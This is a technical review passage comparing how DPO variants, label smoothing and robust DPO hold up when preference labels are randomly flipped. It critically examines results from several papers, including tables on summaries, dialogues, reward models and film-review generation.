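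The choice of ε also favoured robust DPO. For both cDPO and robust DPO, the researchers set ε to the exact rate at which they had flipped labels. This is the correct value for robust DPO, although no developer would know it so precisely. It is probably too high for cDPO, because the best ε for that loss is near zero when many pairs share the same features.

One of the study's simpler variants multiplies each pair's DPO loss by σ(m), which requires no learned network or estimate of ε. If each update treats that weight as a constant, the gradient with respect to m has size σ(m)σ(−m), the same as under the symmetric loss σ(−m). The variant beat DPO by 44, 53 and 37 points on summaries and by 45, 49 and 20 on dialogues, so it did better than robust DPO except at the highest flip rate. It may have succeeded by giving flipped pairs less weight, but the other explanation fits equally well, because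 the variant's ideal margin is also unlimited whenever most labels are correct.

### When most labels are wrong

Kim and colleagues tested their cautious variant, DPO-PRO, against DPO and Dr. DPO. They fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback and treated scores from another reward model, Eurus 7B, as the ground truth. They trained on a preference probability for each pair, mixed with its reverse to simulate flipped labels, so the experiment doesn't cover hard labels, on which DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. The table shows how often Eurus scored a tuned model's answer above the preferred response in the dataset.

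| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8% | 28.2% | 21.8% |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4% | 29.1% | 21.4% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6% | 27.8% | 22.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.3% | 27.7% | 23.2% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2% | 27.0% | 24.1% |

With no preferences flipped, DPO-PRO beats both baselines on the reward-model measures, including average reward, only at the two smaller of the three values of ρ. With 30% flipped, it trails both baselines at all three values. These results, from the paper's table, don't support the claim in its text that DPO-PRO outperforms both baselines on these measures at every noise level, including zero. When GPT-4o mini judged the answers instead, DPO beat every version of DPO-PRO at both 0% and 30% flipped.

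DPO-PRO is ahead on every measure only at 60% noise, where most labels favour the worse response. Unless a method can reverse such labels, it does best to ignore them. When the obviously better response in a pair has a recorded probability of 0.4, DPO trains towards the reversed preference. With ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO can shift that probability by up to 0.15, which is enough to reach one half, so it treats the pair as a tie and learns nothing from it. The same adjustment reduces its performance when most labels are right.

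Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to write reward functions for a maternal health programme that must choose which women health workers call. With no preference labels flipped, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the functions in the training data and DPO-PRO won 35.3%. With 30% flipped, DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. Flipping labels should not nearly double DPO-PRO's win rate, so the results probably vary a great deal between runs.

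### Smoothing in reward models and in DPO

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang and colleagues applied label smoothing to both separate reward models and DPO, so their results are evidence about whether it works equally well in each. The reward models started from Llama 3.2 3B and trained for two passes. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when smoothing replaced the ordinary loss.

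| Training data | Test pairs | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Same dataset | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| HH-RLHF | RewardBench | +3.2 | +3.5 | −7.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Same dataset | −0.7 | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench | −0.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 (doubtful) |
| Skywork-Reward | RewardBench | −2.3 | +5.4 | +1.1 |

The doubtful figure probably relies on a copying error. The paper's detailed scores for the ordinary UltraFeedback model with 40% flips match those for the ordinary HH-RLHF model with no flips exactly in every category.

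Smoothing never changed accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset by more than 0.7 points. We would expect this from the earlier examples, since a finite target mainly limits a model's confidence rather than changing how it ranks new pairs. The changes on RewardBench were larger but went in both directions. With HH-RLHF, smoothing improved accuracy on safety questions by five to seven points at every flip rate, but at 40% flips it lowered accuracy on reasoning questions from 72% to 49%, which outweighed the gain. The paper doesn't report the spread across random seeds, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

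Robust DPO's correction gave similarly mixed results in reward models. Averaged over the five tests, it raised accuracy from 67.8% to 70.0% when 20% of the labels were flipped, but slightly lowered it when 40% were. It also lowered average accuracy at 40% when the doubtful test was left out.

The results for DPO were much less favourable to smoothing. Zhang and colleagues trained policies on HH-RLHF for two passes at β = 0.1 and had GPT-4 compare each with a policy trained by their own two-model method. The table again gives wins minus losses.

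| Loss | Arena-Hard, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | MT-Bench, no flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −6 | −17 | −37 | −19 | −21 | −52 |
| cDPO | −46 | −50 | −66 | −57 | −62 | −35 |
| Robust DPO | −5 | −9 | −27 | −25 | −4 | −29 |

cDPO trailed DPO in five of the six comparisons, usually by 30 to 40 points. The exception is MT-Bench at 40% flips, where the benchmark is so small that the 17-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors.

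Limited movement may not be enough to explain such a large deficit when no flips were planted. If a quarter of the original HH-RLHF labels contradict the majority, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the ideal shared margin only from 1.10 to 0.85. Zhang and colleagues don't report their ε. It may have been much higher, or they may have tuned the baseline poorly.

Robust DPO's advantage over DPO was also smaller than in the Llama 2 experiments. Zhang and colleagues compared the policies with reference answers on three tasks at all three flip rates, counting a tie as half a win. Robust DPO's average win rate was 71.6%, compared with 70.6% for DPO.

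### The film-review experiments of 2024

Chowdhury and colleagues introduced robust DPO and tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier provided the true preferences. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so that each true preference was certain, then flipped 40% of the labels. The next table shows the average score of the generated reviews, where 1 is fully positive. The second column gives the shared margin at which each loss would settle. These margins are calculated rather than taken from the paper, and they assume that cDPO used the 40% flip rate.

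| Loss | Shared margin | Score after 200 steps | 400 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 1 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Robust DPO | No limit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

DPO trained on clean labels also reached 0.99. The final scores closely follow the shared margins, although IPO and cDPO are too similar to separate. SLiC stops at a finite margin but still finished slightly above DPO. Its hinge loss pushes with constant strength, so as long as most labels are correct, flips slow the shared margin's progress towards 1 without lowering that target. SLiC's result suggests that a finite target does no harm in itself, and that IPO and cDPO did worse because flips lowered their margins so much.

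The ranking also depends on the checkpoint. After 400 steps, cDPO and IPO were both well ahead of DPO, but after 1,000 steps they were behind. Their scores changed little during training, whereas DPO's fell sharply and then partly recovered. After 200 steps, about a third of a pass through the 10,000 pairs, DPO scored 0.93, higher than cDPO or IPO at any recorded checkpoint. Stopping DPO early would therefore have helped more than switching to either of them. Robust DPO did better still, but the task suits it, because a loss that encourages unlimited confidence does little harm when every true preference is certain.

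Chowdhury and colleagues also tested the losses on Anthropic's dialogues without flipping any labels. For Llama 2 7B, DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, cDPO by 39.2% and robust DPO by 51.2%. The losses ranked in the same order for a GPT-2 model. For cDPO they reused robust DPO's best ε, 0.1, without tuning it separately.

Other work from 2024 gives less direct evidence. Gao and colleagues measured how win rates fall as noise increases, but they compared kinds of noise rather than losses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* used data with no deliberately flipped labels and found over-optimisation under DPO, IPO and SLiC, so the finite targets of IPO and SLiC did not prevent it.

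### Why smoothing might help a reward model and hurt DPO

Smoothing had the opposite effect in the film-review experiments that used a separate reward model. Chowdhury and colleagues trained reward models on the flipped labels and tuned a policy against each with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Method, 40% flipped | Ordinary loss | Smoothed labels | Robust correction |
|---|---|---|---|
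| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The paper describes the PPO results as similar to those for DPO, but smoothing lowered the score by 0.05 in one case and raised it by 0.09 in the other. Neither this paper nor the one by Zhang and colleagues tests explanations for the results, so those that follow are conjectures.

Shrinking the margins may matter less when the reward model is separate. In DPO, the margin is β times h, so a lower target margin limits how far the policy can move. With a separate reward model, the policy trains in a later stage with its own settings. Many PPO implementations also rescale the training signal within each batch, which largely cancels the effect of shrinking all the rewards by the same factor. If the smoothed reward model ranks responses as well as the ordinary one, the policy can still move a long way towards the better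 responses.

Smoothing might also protect a reward model from over-optimisation. It makes extreme scores less likely, so a feature learned from a few mislabelled pairs would distort the policy less. Unlike reinforcement learning, DPO doesn't search for high-scoring responses, so it would benefit less.

Part of the contrast in Zhang and colleagues' results may come from using different measures. They judged reward models by accuracy, which doesn't depend on the size of the margins, and DPO policies by the quality of their answers, which may depend on it. The planning experiments in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* are consistent with this explanation, since cDPO predicted the judge's preferences best on average but produced worse plans than DPO. But different measures can't explain the film-review results, because the same classifier scored both sets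 of reviews.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If limited movement is the problem, lowering β should let cDPO match DPO. If smoothing helps the reward model by protecting against overrated responses, it should help most when the policy trains for a long time with a weak KL penalty, and very little when the policy is tuned only lightly.

### Short runs and random flips

No model in these comparisons was trained for more than two passes over its preference pairs. The Llama 2 runs and Kim and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs lasted one pass, and the film-review runs lasted 1.6. Finite targets affect the fit to individual pairs most in long runs, when a model has learned the features that pairs share and starts to fit the remaining labels one by one. A one-pass run may end before this happens. The finite target would then have little memorisation to prevent, but it could still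 limit how strongly the model learns the shared preferences.

The experimenters knew which labels they had flipped, but none of them reports how many flipped labels each loss had fitted by the end of training. Zhang and colleagues come closest. They found that most flipped pairs still had high losses after the ordinary reward model finished training, so that model had probably not fitted most of the wrong labels, which left smoothing with little to correct. Counting the fitted labels and comparing the result with held-out pairs would have tested the claim about memorisation directly, whereas win rates give only indirect evidence.

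Random flips are also the easiest kind of error to resist, and robust DPO's formula assumes a single flip rate for all pairs. Patterned errors are harder to resist, and in Xu and colleagues' test every method except FA-DPO performed close to chance at a flip rate of 40%. When no flips were planted, the data contained only annotators' real errors, and cDPO did worse than DPO in both Chowdhury and colleagues' dialogues and Zhang and colleagues' policy comparisons. Robust DPO beat DPO in the dialogues, but in the policy comparisons it matched DPO on Arena-Hard and scored slightly lower on MT-Bench.

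The models range from GPT-2 Large, with under a billion parameters, to Llama 3 8B, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. Larger models may memorise more, which could make a finite target more useful than it appears here.

Most of the papers also test their authors' own method, which usually comes out best. This is less of a concern when comparing DPO, IPO and cDPO, because none of these authors was promoting any of the three. Robust DPO's best results come from its inventors, but it also did much better than DPO in the Llama 2 experiments, whose authors were promoting a rival method. Authors may still tune their baselines less carefully than their own method, and the Llama 2 experiments reused DPO's settings for IPO.
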